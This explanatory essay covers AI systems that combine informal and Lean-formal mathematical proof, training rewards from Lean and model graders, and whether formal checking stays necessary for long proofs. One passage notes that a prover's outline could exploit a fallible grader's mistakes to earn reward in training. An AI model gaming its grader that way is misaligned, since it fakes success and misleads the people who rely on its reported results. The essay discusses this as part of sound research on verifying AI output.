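
Several systems combine informal and formal proof. Aristotle, for example, first writes an informal proof, splits it into short lemmas, and translates their statements into Lean. It then uses tree search to look for proofs of the lemmas. If the theorem remains unproved, Aristotle keeps the proved lemmas, revises the rest and tries again.

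One of Aristotle's informal arguments for Problem 4 of 2025 included the claim that a strictly decreasing sequence of positive integers must eventually become constant. This is impossible, because each term of a strictly decreasing sequence is smaller than the one before. The mistake came from confusing three meanings of "decreasing". Aristotle fixed it while writing the Lean proof, and the comments in the final code explain the corrected argument.

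*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a system that uses both kinds of supervisor in training. One model writes an informal proof, a second turns it into a Lean outline with unproved lemmas, and a third proves the lemmas. The third model is trained on feedback from Lean alone, with a reward of 1 for a verified proof and −1 otherwise. The second model gets a reward of 1 only if its outline has at least three lemmas, passes Lean's check of the structure, and scores at least 0.7 from a model grader. The grader's criteria include whether the lemmas are easier than the theorem. An informal prover also checks for false lemmas, which is more efficient than refuting them in Lean.

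It is sensible to use a fallible grader here, because if it approves a false lemma, the third model can't prove it and the system only loses some time. An outline that exploits the grader's mistakes might earn reward in training, but Lean would still reject any attempted proof of a false theorem. Seed-Prover 1.5 used this arrangement to solve 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours.

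When a training problem comes with an informal proof, Aristotle uses a model grader to discard Lean proofs that don't follow it. Lean can't do this, since it accepts any valid proof.

The largest AI companies disclose less. A timeline by the Lean FRO lists several 2026 results that these companies released with Lean proofs. In one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped to show that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. As with the Riemann hypothesis, this does not show whether the companies used Lean to train the models.

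### A passing aid or a growing need?

One view is that formal checking was a training aid that AI has outgrown. Before the 2025 Olympiad, Lemmata found that general reasoning models could at best solve the easiest problem of 2024, and said it would usually bet on specialised systems with the same budget. Within months, general models had won gold in hours without using Lean. *Seed-Prover 1.5*, itself a paper on formal proving, reports that DeepSeekMath-V2, which reasons in ordinary language, got a nearly perfect score on the 2024 Putnam competition, while AlphaProof solved only 56% of the Putnam problems it was tested on, even at its highest computing budget. Models that reason in ordinary language can also learn from far more human writing and attempt problems that nobody has stated in Lean. If someone wants a certificate, the model can write the Lean proof afterwards.

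The opposite view is that long proofs need a formal checker. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses 29,511 theorems. For a 99% chance that none of them contains an undetected mistake, the risk for each would have to be about one in three million. No model grader or human expert has come near that in published tests. Lean applies the same rules to every theorem. *Aristotle* adds that checking a complicated informal proof can be almost as hard for a person as writing it, so experts can't simply take over where graders fail.

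The evidence on training favours the first view, at least in competition mathematics. Provers trained with model graders have matched those trained with Lean, even though the graders make mistakes. The second view is much stronger for certifying long proofs, because a grader's mistake there doesn't average out.

It is less clear what will happen when training moves to problems that experts can't mark. DeepSeek's grader learned from proofs that mathematicians could judge, and the automatic labels agreed with experts where experts could check them. This doesn't show how well the grader would do on a thousand-page proof. To find out, researchers could turn proofs checked in Lean into careful prose, plant false steps in them, and count how many a grader finds as the proofs get longer.
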